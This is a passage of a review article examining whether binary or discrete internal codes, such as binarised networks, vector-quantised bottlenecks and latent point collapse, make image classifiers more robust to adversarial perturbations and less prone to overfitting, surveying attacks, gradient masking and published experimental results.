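# Do binary or discrete internal codes make neural networks more robust to input perturbations and overfitting?

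## What discrete codes, robustness and overfitting mean here

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers. An image classifier, for example, passes a list of pixel values through several hidden layers to produce a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies its inputs by its own weights and adds up the products to get a weighted sum, called its pre-activation. The unit then applies a simple function to this sum and passes the result, its activation, to the next layer. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

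In an ordinary, full-precision network the activations are floating-point numbers, so a slightly different image nearly always produces slightly different activations. Other networks use a discrete code, an internal representation whose entries can take only a small fixed set of values. Such a code can remove the effect of a small change to the image or amplify it. Suppose a unit outputs +1 or -1 according to the sign of its pre-activation, and a small change to the image lowers that pre-activation from 0.40 to 0.37. The output stays at +1, so the unit passes none of the change to later layers, which is why discrete codes might make networks more robust. Had the pre-activation started at 0.01, the same drop would have flipped the output from +1 to -1, a far bigger jump than a ReLU unit would have made. Discrete codes might also reduce memorisation, because a code with few possible values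 has less room for the incidental details of individual training images. These intuitions are not enough to show that discrete codes improve robustness or reduce overfitting.

Binarized networks were originally built for efficiency rather than robustness. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) wanted to save memory and power by replacing most arithmetic with bitwise operations. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) proposed resistance to some attacks as a further benefit.

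### Four kinds of discretisation

A network has binary activations when its hidden units output only two values, usually +1 and -1. Courbariaux and colleagues mostly used the sign function, which gives +1 for a pre-activation of zero or more and -1 otherwise. They also tried a random version, in which the probability of +1 rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the pre-activation goes from -1 to 1.

Binary weights are a property of the connections between units. *BinaryConnect* (Courbariaux, Bengio and David, 2015) restricted the weights to +1 and -1 when computing outputs and gradients, but kept ordinary ReLU activations. With its weights fixed, such a network is still a continuous function of its input, because it does not round its activations to discrete values.

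Vector quantisation rounds a whole vector at once. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced a model in which an encoder network turns an image into a set of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry, by Euclidean distance, in a learned list called a codebook. Everything after this step depends only on which entries were nearest. One version compressed a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32-by-32 grid of codes with 512 possible values each, which takes about 43 times fewer bits. Van den Oord and colleagues hoped that such codes would capture features spanning many pixels and would not waste capacity on noise and imperceptible detail.

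Discretised inputs are a separate case, because the rounding happens before the network and the hidden layers can be ordinary. One technique in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) reduces an image's colour depth, so that a greyscale pixel has only a few possible values instead of 256. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, where the point at which the digits switch marks the level.

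Discrete internal codes here are binary activations and vector-quantised bottlenecks. Binary weights and discretised pixels also matter because many experiments combine them with one of these codes. A binarised neural network (BNN) has both binary activations and binary weights, so if it withstands an attack better than its full-precision counterpart, the weights may be the cause. Galloway and colleagues expected both to help, because they thought that coarse weights highly regularised BNNs and that BNNs were also more discontinuous than ordinary networks. Some of their networks also drew the weights at random at test time, which is another possible cause of any added robustness.

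Few BNNs are binary throughout. In Courbariaux and colleagues' design, the first layer receives 8-bit pixel values, and Galloway and colleagues kept the first layer's weights and activations in floating point. A small change to the image therefore goes through ordinary arithmetic before it reaches a rounding step.

### Training through a rounding step

Networks learn by gradient descent. Training computes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, by multiplying derivatives backwards through the layers, and then adjusts the weights to lower the error. A sign function prevents this because it is flat on both sides of its threshold. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and one zero factor makes the whole product zero. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) pointed out in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* that gradients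 can never flow through such a unit.

They compared several ways round the problem, and the one that caught on is the straight-through estimator, which Courbariaux and colleagues trace to lectures by Geoffrey Hinton. The network rounds as usual when it computes its output. On the way back, the training procedure treats the rounding step as if it had been a smooth function, in the simplest case one with a slope of 1. Courbariaux and colleagues used a clipped version. If *r* is the pre-activation, *q* = sign(*r*) is the output, and *g_q* is the gradient of the error with respect to *q*, the gradient passed back to *r* is

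$$g_r = g_q \cdot 1_{|r| \le 1}$$

where the last factor is 1 when *r* lies between -1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. With *g_q* = 0.5, a unit whose pre-activation is 0.3 passes back 0.5, and a unit whose pre-activation is 2.4 passes back nothing. Leaving out the clipping made performance significantly worse. For binary weights, the training procedure keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, adds the many small updates to that copy, and uses only its sign in the forward computation.

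Vector quantisation needs the same trick, so van den Oord and colleagues copied the gradient from the chosen codebook entry to the encoder's output. Because the codebook entries receive no gradient this way, they also added one term to the training objective that pulls each chosen entry towards the encoder's output and another that keeps the encoder's output close to the entry. *DiVeQ* (2025) gives the usual formula for the copying step, *z* + sg[*ẑ* − *z*], where *z* is the original vector, *ẑ* is its rounded version, and sg marks a quantity that the gradient calculation treats as constant. The formula equals *ẑ* but has a slope of 1 with respect to *z*.

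None of this yields the true gradient, and the name refers to more than one method. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the crude version, which replaces the derivative with a constant, from an estimator derived for units that switch on at random with a known probability. The choice can affect accuracy considerably. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), using the slope-of-1 version in the hidden layer kept test accuracy below about 93%, while a different estimator there gave more than 98%.

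Attackers face the same obstacle because most strong attacks also follow gradients. An attack that uses a poor substitute gradient can fail even when the network is easy to fool. This is called gradient masking.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it formally for an image *x* that the network classifies correctly, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial example is then any other valid image within a distance ε (epsilon) of *x* that the network puts in a different class. This maximum distance ε is the perturbation budget.

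A budget has to specify how distance is measured. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms allow quite different attacks. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of BNNs, used budgets of 0.03 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for its fixed-budget tests on CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 gives an L2 distance of about 1.66, more than three times the L2 budget.

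Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. A measured value is an upper limit, because a better attack might have found adversarial examples that this one missed. Some papers rescale it. Zhao and colleagues divide accuracy under attack by accuracy on unmodified images, so a network that falls from 90% to 45% scores 50%, as does one that falls from 60% to 30%.

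In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be full class scores or just the predicted label. Black-box attackers can also train a substitute network, attack it, and try the resulting images on the target. This is useful against discrete codes because the substitute can be smooth even when the target is not.

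Five attacks recur throughout the literature:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computes the gradient of the error once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the error.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack using gradients alone, repeats smaller steps of that kind and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one.
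- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), minimises the size of the change together with a penalty that favours misclassification.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines two versions of PGD that choose their own step size, another white-box attack, and a black-box attack that needs no gradients.

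For this reason, older robustness figures need some care. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

### The linearity hypothesis, and why random noise is a weaker test

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function with many inputs, tiny changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output. ReLU networks are piecewise linear by design, which makes them easier to train, and people tune smoother networks to operate mostly in a nearly linear range. Researchers had earlier attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

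Suppose a single unit is connected to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, every weight is +0.01 or -0.01, and the L-infinity budget ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each value whose weight is positive and lower each value whose weight is negative. Each change then adds 0.0314 × 0.01 to the pre-activation, for a total shift of about 0.96. In general, this shift is ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs. If the direction of each change is instead random, with either direction equally likely, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is ε*m*√*n*, or about 0.017. The attacker's shift is √3,072, or about 55, times as large, even though each value changes by the same amount in both cases.

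A shift of 0.96 is large for this unit. If its weight signs are unrelated to the image and the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pre-activation is typically around 0.32 in size. If the unit has a binary activation with its threshold at zero and a pre-activation of +0.32, its margin, the distance to the threshold, is 0.32. Rounding removes random changes of ±0.017, but the chosen change of 0.96 can take the pre-activation to -0.64 and flip the output.

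The example somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage. Weights of unequal size lower the ratio, to about 44 if they follow a bell curve, and no single change to an image is ideal against every unit in a layer. But the gap between chosen and random changes also exists beyond this example. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that linear classifiers' robustness to random noise, measured in L2, exceeds their robustness to adversarial changes by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. Training on noisy images also gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a random change of plus or minus the full budget added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, against 89.4% for a network without such training. Good accuracy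 on noisy images is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

If excessive linearity is the problem, a hard threshold looks like a remedy, and Galloway and colleagues give this hypothesis as one of their main reasons for trying BNNs. But as the worked example shows, the weighted sum before the threshold is just as linear in a binary unit as in any other. There is also evidence against the hypothesis itself. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes it as generally accepted at the time, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were markedly nonlinear even close to an input, and more so in the FGSM direction than in random ones.

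### Overfitting

A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the difference in accuracy between the training data and new data. A network that classifies 99% of its training images correctly and 90% of new ones has a gap of 9 percentage points.

Overfitting and adversarial vulnerability are separate faults, so evidence that discrete codes reduce one is not evidence that they reduce the other. Fawzi and colleagues give an example with images that each contain one vertical or one horizontal line. They brighten every pixel of the vertical-line images by a tiny amount and darken every pixel of the others by the same amount. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right, so it has no generalisation gap. But it doesn't use the direction of the line, so an almost invisible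 change in overall brightness is enough to make it misclassify an image. Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, did not make networks significantly less vulnerable to adversarial examples.

The gap can also shrink because the network fits its training data badly. Galloway and colleagues saw some of this on handwritten digits, where their plain binary networks underfitted more than full-precision ones and had error rates of about 2%, compared with 1%. A real benefit should improve accuracy on new data, even if training accuracy falls. Courbariaux and colleagues saw this with BinaryConnect on CIFAR-10, where the training error measure rose and the error rate on held-out images fell. But their networks had binary weights and full-precision activations, so the improvement cannot have come from a discrete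 code.

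## The case that rounding removes small perturbations

The argument that discrete codes make networks robust usually starts with a single binary unit, whose output changes only if an attacker pushes its pre-activation across the threshold. The unit's weights determine how far a perturbation of a given size can move the pre-activation.

### When a bit holds

As in the earlier linearity example, the worst attack within an L-infinity budget of ε moves every input value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. For a unit with weights *w*, this shifts the pre-activation *z* by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the L1 norm of *w*. So the output keeps its sign under every change within the budget whenever

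$$|z| > \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, prove this condition for a linear classifier that outputs a sign. They also give the L2 version, which replaces the L1 norm of *w* with its Euclidean length. If |*z*| is smaller than the largest shift, an attacker who knows the weights can flip the output, unless some pixels are too close to black or white to move by the full amount.

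The 3,072 weights in that example have an L1 norm of 30.72, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of 0.96. The worst attack lowers a pre-activation of 1.5 only to 0.54, which is safe, but it can lower a pre-activation of 0.5 to -0.46, changing its sign. Dividing each pre-activation by 30.72 gives the largest budget it can withstand, about 12/255 for 1.5 and 4/255 for 0.5. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can shift this unit by only 0.28, so both are safe.

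If every unit in a binary layer meets the condition, the layer produces the same code for every image within the budget. Anything that depends only on that code, including the predicted class, also stays the same, whatever the later weights are. This is a proof, so it holds for any attack within the budget. It applies directly to a layer that receives the image. If ordinary layers come first, as in many BNNs, the relevant ε is the largest change those layers can pass on, which may be much bigger than the change to the pixels.

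The condition is also hard to meet. The example unit has a pre-activation of only about 0.32 when its weights are unrelated to the image, so it can reach 1.5 only if its weights match the image unusually well. And the guarantee holds only if every unit is safe at once. If a layer had 1,000 units and each independently had a 99% chance of being safe, all of them would be safe for fewer than one image in 20,000.

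But a prediction can stay the same when a few bits flip. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that guarantees this for classifiers that compare each input value with several thresholds and look up groups of the resulting bits in memory tables. Each class has its own tables and gets a point for every group whose bit pattern occurred in its training data. In one example, the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the inputs are 0.34 and 0.74. If each input can shift by up to 0.07, it can cross only one threshold, so at most two bits can change. If the limit is 0.05, none can. When *q* groups contain a bit that can change, the winning class loses at most *q* points and a rival gains at most *q*, so a lead of more than 2*q* guarantees that the prediction stays the same.

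The rounding here applies to inputs rather than hidden units, but the reasoning is the same. Coutinho and colleagues conclude that a discrete code is constant within each region of input space, but that a given input may lie close to the edge of its region. Finer encodings put more thresholds within reach of a small perturbation. When they used finer encodings in otherwise identical models, attacks could become much more successful, even where accuracy on unmodified images barely changed.

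Similarly, in vector quantisation, a hidden vector at distance *d*₁ from its nearest codebook entry and *d*₂ from the next nearest keeps its code as long as the attacker moves it by less than (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/2. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, apply the idea to messages between parts of a network, and argue that a codebook makes a message insensitive to noise within a category. Their support is a bound on how far an average over *n* examples can differ from the true average. Without a codebook, the bound has an extra term that grows with how steeply later layers respond to their input. But the bound applies to random samples, so it is little guide to what happens when an attacker picks the worst change for one image.

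### Circuits and error-correcting codes

Digital electronics relies on the same principle. As a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains, designers set stricter limits on the voltages a component may send than on the voltages the next one must accept. The gap between these limits is called the noise margin. If a component must send a 0 as 0.5 volts or less, and the next must read anything up to 1 volt as a 0, noise of up to 0.5 volts does no harm. Each component also sends out a clean voltage, so noise doesn't accumulate along a chain. By analogy, a stack of binary layers would remove at every layer the small disturbances that a stack of ReLU layers would carry through to the end.

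Circuit designers estimate the noise and forbid voltages between those that represent 0 and 1, but ordinary training doesn't stop a pre-activation from landing very close to the rounding threshold. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this in networks whose units output 1 when an accumulated input passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Random noise with standard deviation σ has a 50% chance of flipping the output of a unit right at its threshold, about a 16% chance at a distance of σ, and about a 2% chance at 2σ. The method therefore adds a penalty to the training objective for every unit that comes within a chosen distance of its threshold. Some units stay close anyway because they matter too much to the classification, so the method also makes the units fire at random with some probability.

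Error-correcting codes suggest a different kind of protection, in which extra bits let a receiver recover a message even if a few bits arrive wrong. A wide binary layer might work similarly if many of its units recorded overlapping features. *CodNN* (Raviv, Jain and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this comparison for sign units with binary inputs. It shows, however, that unless a unit's output is constant, flipping a single bit of some input changes the output. Such a unit therefore needs added redundancy to be robust on every input.

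Raviv and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes sign(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃). For the inputs 1, -1 and 1, the sum and the output are both -1. If *x*₂ goes missing, the sum becomes 0 and the output flips to +1. They add a fourth input equal to the product of the other three, here -1, which brings the sum to -2. Now any one of the four inputs can go missing and the output is still -1. Binarising a network doesn't add this kind of redundancy, though training might happen to produce it in a BNN.

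### Stopping the linear build-up

Another argument starts from the linearity hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a shallow linear model can't stay constant around each training point while giving different points different outputs. A deep network can represent such a function, but standard training doesn't require it to. Binary layers provide some of this local constancy by design, because the output changes only when a bit flips.

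Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018) make this argument about activations in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*. A ReLU unit can pass the whole shift in its pre-activation to the next layer, which again adds up many such changes. If the pre-activation in the example above were 1.5, a ReLU unit could pass on a change of 0.96, while a sign unit's output would stay the same.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Accuracy under PGD rose as the activations got coarser, from 48.7% at full precision to 63.2% at 3 bits, 70.5% at 2 bits and 72.4% at 1 bit. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 87.6% to 81.4% in the 1-bit case. The rise under PGD looks like good evidence for the position, but another result casts doubt on it. When training also adjusted the rounding thresholds, the 2-bit network scored 79.8% under PGD and 76.4% under FGSM, though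 PGD should do at least as much damage as the single-step FGSM. Lin, Gan and Han (2019) re-implemented the method in *Defensive Quantization* and attributed its apparent robustness to gradient masking.

A sign unit discards how far its pre-activation was from zero, but *The Sign Code* (2026) suggests that this loss need not do much harm. Göring, Zhang and colleagues kept the sign of every hidden activation in ordinary trained networks and replaced its size with a random number. Residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, still classified 93% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Flipping 20% of the signs instead cut accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing. So the signs carry most of the information these networks need, and a defence that kept them fixed would preserve that information. The same result suggests that sign flips can do serious harm, and *Binary Ensemble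 Neural Network* (2018) proves that in a simple one-layer model binary activations make the output vary more under small random noise.

### Tests on binarised networks

Galloway and colleagues ran the first formal tests of BNNs against adversarial attacks, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They started from a small convolutional network, in which each layer slides shared sets of weights, called filters, across the image. The first layer had 64, 128 or 256 filters and later layers had twice as many. They compared four versions:

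- The full-precision network had ordinary weights and ReLU activations.
- The plain binary network had hidden weights and activations of +1 and -1.
- The scaled binary network also multiplied its hidden activations by a small learned number, because values of +1 and -1 add up to much larger sums than usual.
- The stochastic network was a scaled binary network that drew the weights of one layer at random each time it processed an image.

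The table gives MNIST accuracy for the widest networks, none of which had adversarial training. In the transferred attack, the FGSM images came from a substitute, a small ReLU network that Galloway and colleagues trained to imitate the target.

| Network | Unmodified images | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Transferred FGSM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision | 98.9% | 74% | 17% | 73% |
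| Plain binary | 97.7% | 89% | 78% | 39% |
| Scaled binary | 98.8% | 73% | 16% | 54% |

Under direct FGSM, the plain binary network did far better than the full-precision one, but the advantage depended on width. With 64 filters, it had almost disappeared at ε = 0.1 (75% against 74%). The scaled network did no better than full precision with 256 filters and considerably worse with 64 (56% against 74%). Multiplying a two-valued activation by a constant leaves it two-valued, so if rounding protected the plain network, it should have protected the scaled one about as well.

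The last column is even harder to reconcile with real robustness. With the same budget, the plain binary network kept 78% accuracy against an attacker who knew its weights and 39% against one who didn't, although extra knowledge should never make an attack weaker. The full-precision network shows the expected order, with 17% against the attacker who knew its weights and 73% against the one who didn't.

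Galloway and colleagues attributed this to large class scores, which the last step of a classifier turns into probabilities. In the plain binary networks with 64 filters, these scores were about four times as large as in the others. The top class then gets a probability so close to 1 that the gradient nearly vanishes, leaving little gradient for FGSM to use in choosing a perturbation. The learned scaling factor fixes this problem and removes most of the apparent robustness to FGSM.

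They suspected a second form of gradient masking that scaling does not remove. In a toy network that learned the logical AND of two inputs, rounding the middle layer gave the gradient sharp edges and peaks. With twice as many hidden units, the gradient was almost useless for guiding an attack. They thought this masking gave scaled BNNs their advantage against attacks that aim for a particular wrong class, but they also believed binary units had a regularising effect and gave the toy network a better decision boundary.

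After 100 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, all but two of the full-precision networks had zero accuracy, and the best had 1.8%. The widest plain binary network had 22%, and the stochastic network with 64 filters had 71%. After 1,000 steps, which took about a hundred times as long as training the networks, a plain binary network still had 19% and the stochastic one 38%.

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so these numbers don't measure robustness to changes of a limited size. An attacker without a limit could always redraw a 3 as an 8, so any remaining accuracy only shows that the search failed. A small adversarial change may still have existed. Much of the 71% also comes from randomness, since a plain binary network of the same width kept only 7% accuracy. Galloway and colleagues describe an attack of *n* steps on the stochastic version as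 in effect an attack on *n* different networks. The stochastic network with 64 filters was also less accurate to begin with, misclassifying about 8% of unmodified digits.

On CIFAR-10 they reported results only for transferred attacks, with ε = 0.3, nearly ten times the common budget of 8/255. At 256 filters, the full-precision network was 22% accurate under attack and the scaled binary one 21%. After training on FGSM examples, the figures were 19% and 28%, a modest advantage for the binary network, though guessing would give 10%. They concluded that binarisation had brought no substantial improvement against single-step attacks.

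### Coarser pixels and binary networks

Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, varied pixel precision and network precision separately. They reasoned that discretisation means a change must be larger to have any effect, and that it limits an attacker to fewer possible altered images. For 2-bit pixels, they divided the 256 brightness levels into four bands of 64 and replaced each pixel with the middle value of its band. All their attacks were white-box FGSM. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training.

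| Pixels | Network | Unmodified images | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Full-precision | 86.5% | 61.1% | 55.2% | 47.1% |
| 8-bit | BNN | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.9% | 38.6% |
| 4-bit | Full-precision | 81.1% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 37.3% |
| 4-bit | BNN | 81.9% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 36.8% |
| 2-bit | Full-precision | 82.0% | 79.1% | 79.3% | 39.6% |
| 2-bit | BNN | 81.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 36.7% |

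Nearly all the benefit comes from quantising the input pixels. At ε = 8/255, going from 8-bit to 2-bit pixels raises the full-precision network's accuracy from 61.1% to 79.1%, while binarising the network but keeping 8-bit pixels lowers it to 55.1%. With 8-bit pixels, the binarised network was more robust than the full-precision one only at perturbation budgets of 2/255 or less.

The benefit of 2-bit pixels may be narrower than it looks. The middle of each band is 32 levels from the nearest edge. If an attacker starts from an already rounded image and the system rounds again after the attack, changes of 8 or 16 levels disappear, but a change of 32 can just reach the next band. This closely matches the results, in which accuracy hardly moves at 8/255 and 16/255 and then collapses at 32/255. With 4-bit pixels, the nearest edge is 8 levels away, and accuracy has already dropped at 8/255. On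 MNIST, a BNN with 2-bit pixels scored 96.4% both on unmodified images and at ε = 0.1, a change of about 26 levels, and 60.7% at ε = 0.2, or 51 levels.

*Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) reports the same behaviour for rounded inputs, where rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. It describes this as a property of the inference interface rather than of the learned representation. An attacker who could alter the original 8-bit image could make more changes that survive rounding. If brightness levels were evenly spread, about a fifth of the pixels would be close enough to the edge of their band for a change of 8 levels to move them into another.

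Binary networks looked more robust on MNIST if they were large. With four hidden layers of 6,144 units and 8-bit pixels, Panda and colleagues measured 89.4% accuracy for the binary network and 75.9% for the full-precision network at ε = 0.1. With 600 units per layer, the full-precision network was more robust from ε = 0.2 upwards. On CIFAR-100, they combined 2-bit pixels with binary networks that use scaling factors. Accuracy then fell by 1.6 points between unmodified images and ε = 16/255, compared with 2.4 points for full precision. On ImageNet, the losses were 0.9 points for binary networks and 2.8 for full precision. They called the intrinsic advantage of binary networks slight. Since they used only FGSM, gradient masking could explain even the larger gap on MNIST, as it did for the plain binary networks of Galloway and colleagues.

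### Adding adversarial training

Adversarial training helps full-precision networks a lot but often doesn't help binary ones. In Panda and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit pixels, it raised the full-precision network's accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 61.1% to 72.2% but lowered the binary network's from 55.1% to 53.1%. The large MNIST network was an exception. Its binary version gained nothing at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.3 its accuracy rose from 33.6% to 65.8%, slightly above the full-precision version's.

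Galloway and colleagues had seen a similar problem when training on FGSM examples, which lowered their widest plain binary network's accuracy under that same attack from 89% to 79% at ε = 0.1. Training on PGD examples worked much better for the scaled binary network. With 256 filters, it reached 85.6% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3, compared with 85% for the full-precision network, but with 64 filters it reached 67%, compared with 80.2%.

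Both groups attributed this to the weights. During training, the real-valued copies behind the binary weights drift away from zero, so fewer weights change sign and the network becomes less able to adjust. If this explanation is right, a network with binary activations and ordinary weights might benefit more from adversarial training than a full BNN does.

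## The case that binary class codes in the last layer make classifiers robust

Binarised networks get their codes by rounding in the hidden layers, but a classifier can also develop a nearly binary code during training without any rounding. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2023), in *Emergence of Latent Binary Encoding in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, produced such a code by adding one layer to a network and one term to its training objective. All the training images of a class ended up at the same corner of a hypercube, a cube generalised to any number of dimensions. In later versions of the paper, they reported that it took far larger changes to an image to fool these networks than to fool ordinary ones.

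### Neural collapse

Ordinary classifiers do something similar if training continues long after they classify every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It happens in the penultimate layer, which outputs the vector that the final layer turns into class scores.

*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides neural collapse into four parts. The vectors of images in the same class draw together around the class mean. The class means settle at equal distances from their common centre, with the angles between them equal and as wide as possible, which is about 96 degrees for ten classes. The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean. The network comes to predict the class with the nearest mean.

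The class means then form a simplex, the equivalent of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron in any number of dimensions. A simplex in *P* dimensions has at most *P* + 1 corners, while a hypercube has 2^*P*. In six dimensions, a simplex has at most 7 corners and a hypercube has 64, so the ten classes of CIFAR-10 can each have a corner of the hypercube but can't form a simplex.

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's collapse is also stricter than neural collapse as usually measured. The usual measure divides the spread within classes by the spread between them, so it can shrink just because the classes move apart. In their first experiments, the spread within classes grew during training, except in the networks with the extra term.

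### How a penalty pulls each class to one point

The method has its simplest form in the latest version of the work, *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (2023, revised 2025). Sbailò and Ghiringhelli insert a linear layer, with no activation function, just before the classifier. If *z* is this layer's output, the training objective for one image is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \gamma \lVert z \rVert^2$$

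The first term is the cross-entropy, a standard error measure that falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. The second term penalizes the squared length of *z*, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The two terms pull in opposite directions. The cross-entropy pushes *z* away from zero, towards values that favour the correct class, but its push fades as the network becomes confident. The penalty pulls *z* back towards zero, and its pull grows with distance. Setting the two gradients equal and opposite gives the point of balance for an image of class *y*:

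$$z = \frac{1}{2\gamma} \sum_i p_i \,(W_y - W_i)$$

where *p_i* is the probability the network gives to class *i* and *W_i* is the final layer's weight vector for that class.

With two classes and a single unit whose final weights are +1 and -1, the balance lies at +0.34 for one class and -0.34 for the other if γ is 1. If γ is 100, it lies at about +0.005 and -0.005. In both cases the unit holds a one-bit code, even though the network does no rounding.

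Sbailò and Ghiringhelli derive the collapse by showing that each class must lie in a thin shell around zero, whose thickness shrinks in proportion to 1/γ. They assume that the gradient never gets close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with an equilibrium, where the gradient is zero. A shorter argument gives much the same result. With the final weights held fixed, the objective depends only on *z* and the class, and for each class it is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Training therefore pulls all images of a class to the same point. Without the penalty, there is no minimum for correctly separated images, because the cross-entropy keeps falling as *z* grows.

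Both arguments assume that training can move each image's *z* freely. This is a fair approximation for training images in a large network, but it doesn't apply to new images or ones an attacker has altered.

Neither argument explains why the points should sit at the corners of a hypercube. If *z* and the final weights are rotated together, the class scores and the length of *z* stay the same, so the objective has the same value for the corners as for any rotated arrangement. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli do not explain the corners. The cause may be the optimiser they used, AdamW, which scales the update for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes.

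### From binary encoding to latent point collapse

The 2023 workshop paper used a different penalty, which grows as the exponential of each coordinate's square. This one does favour corners if it is summed over the coordinates, because for a fixed length of *z* the sum is smallest when all the coordinates have the same size. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli tested it on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, and reported faster collapse and better accuracy. They called the result binary encoding and made no claim about adversarial robustness.

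In an intermediate revision, Sbailò and Ghiringhelli moved to larger networks and colour images and made robustness the main result. They still attributed the benefits to binary encoding. They compared the network to a landscape with one basin for each class, and argued that an image is less likely to end up in the wrong basin if each basin drains to a single fixed point. They acknowledged that a principled explanation was still missing.

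By February 2025 the name had changed to latent point collapse, and the explanation had shifted from two-valued coordinates to compression. The evidence for a binary code moved to an appendix. For each unit, Sbailò and Ghiringhelli fitted two bell curves to its values over the training set and measured the distance between the peaks. With the penalty, the average separation was about 20 standard deviations on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on CIFAR-100, compared with about 2 and about 1 without it.

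However, the code is only approximately binary. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the coordinates' absolute values was about 20% of their mean. Since the network is still a continuous function, a small change to an image can leave *z* anywhere between the corners. A sign unit would at least map it to one of them.

### What the experiments found

For the latest version, Sbailò and Ghiringhelli trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. They put a linear layer before the classifier, with 64 units in the ResNet-18 and 128 in the ResNet-50. They trained both networks for 800 epochs, or passes through the data. The penalty's weight, γ, started at 0.01 and grew by 5% per epoch until it reached one million, after about 380 epochs.

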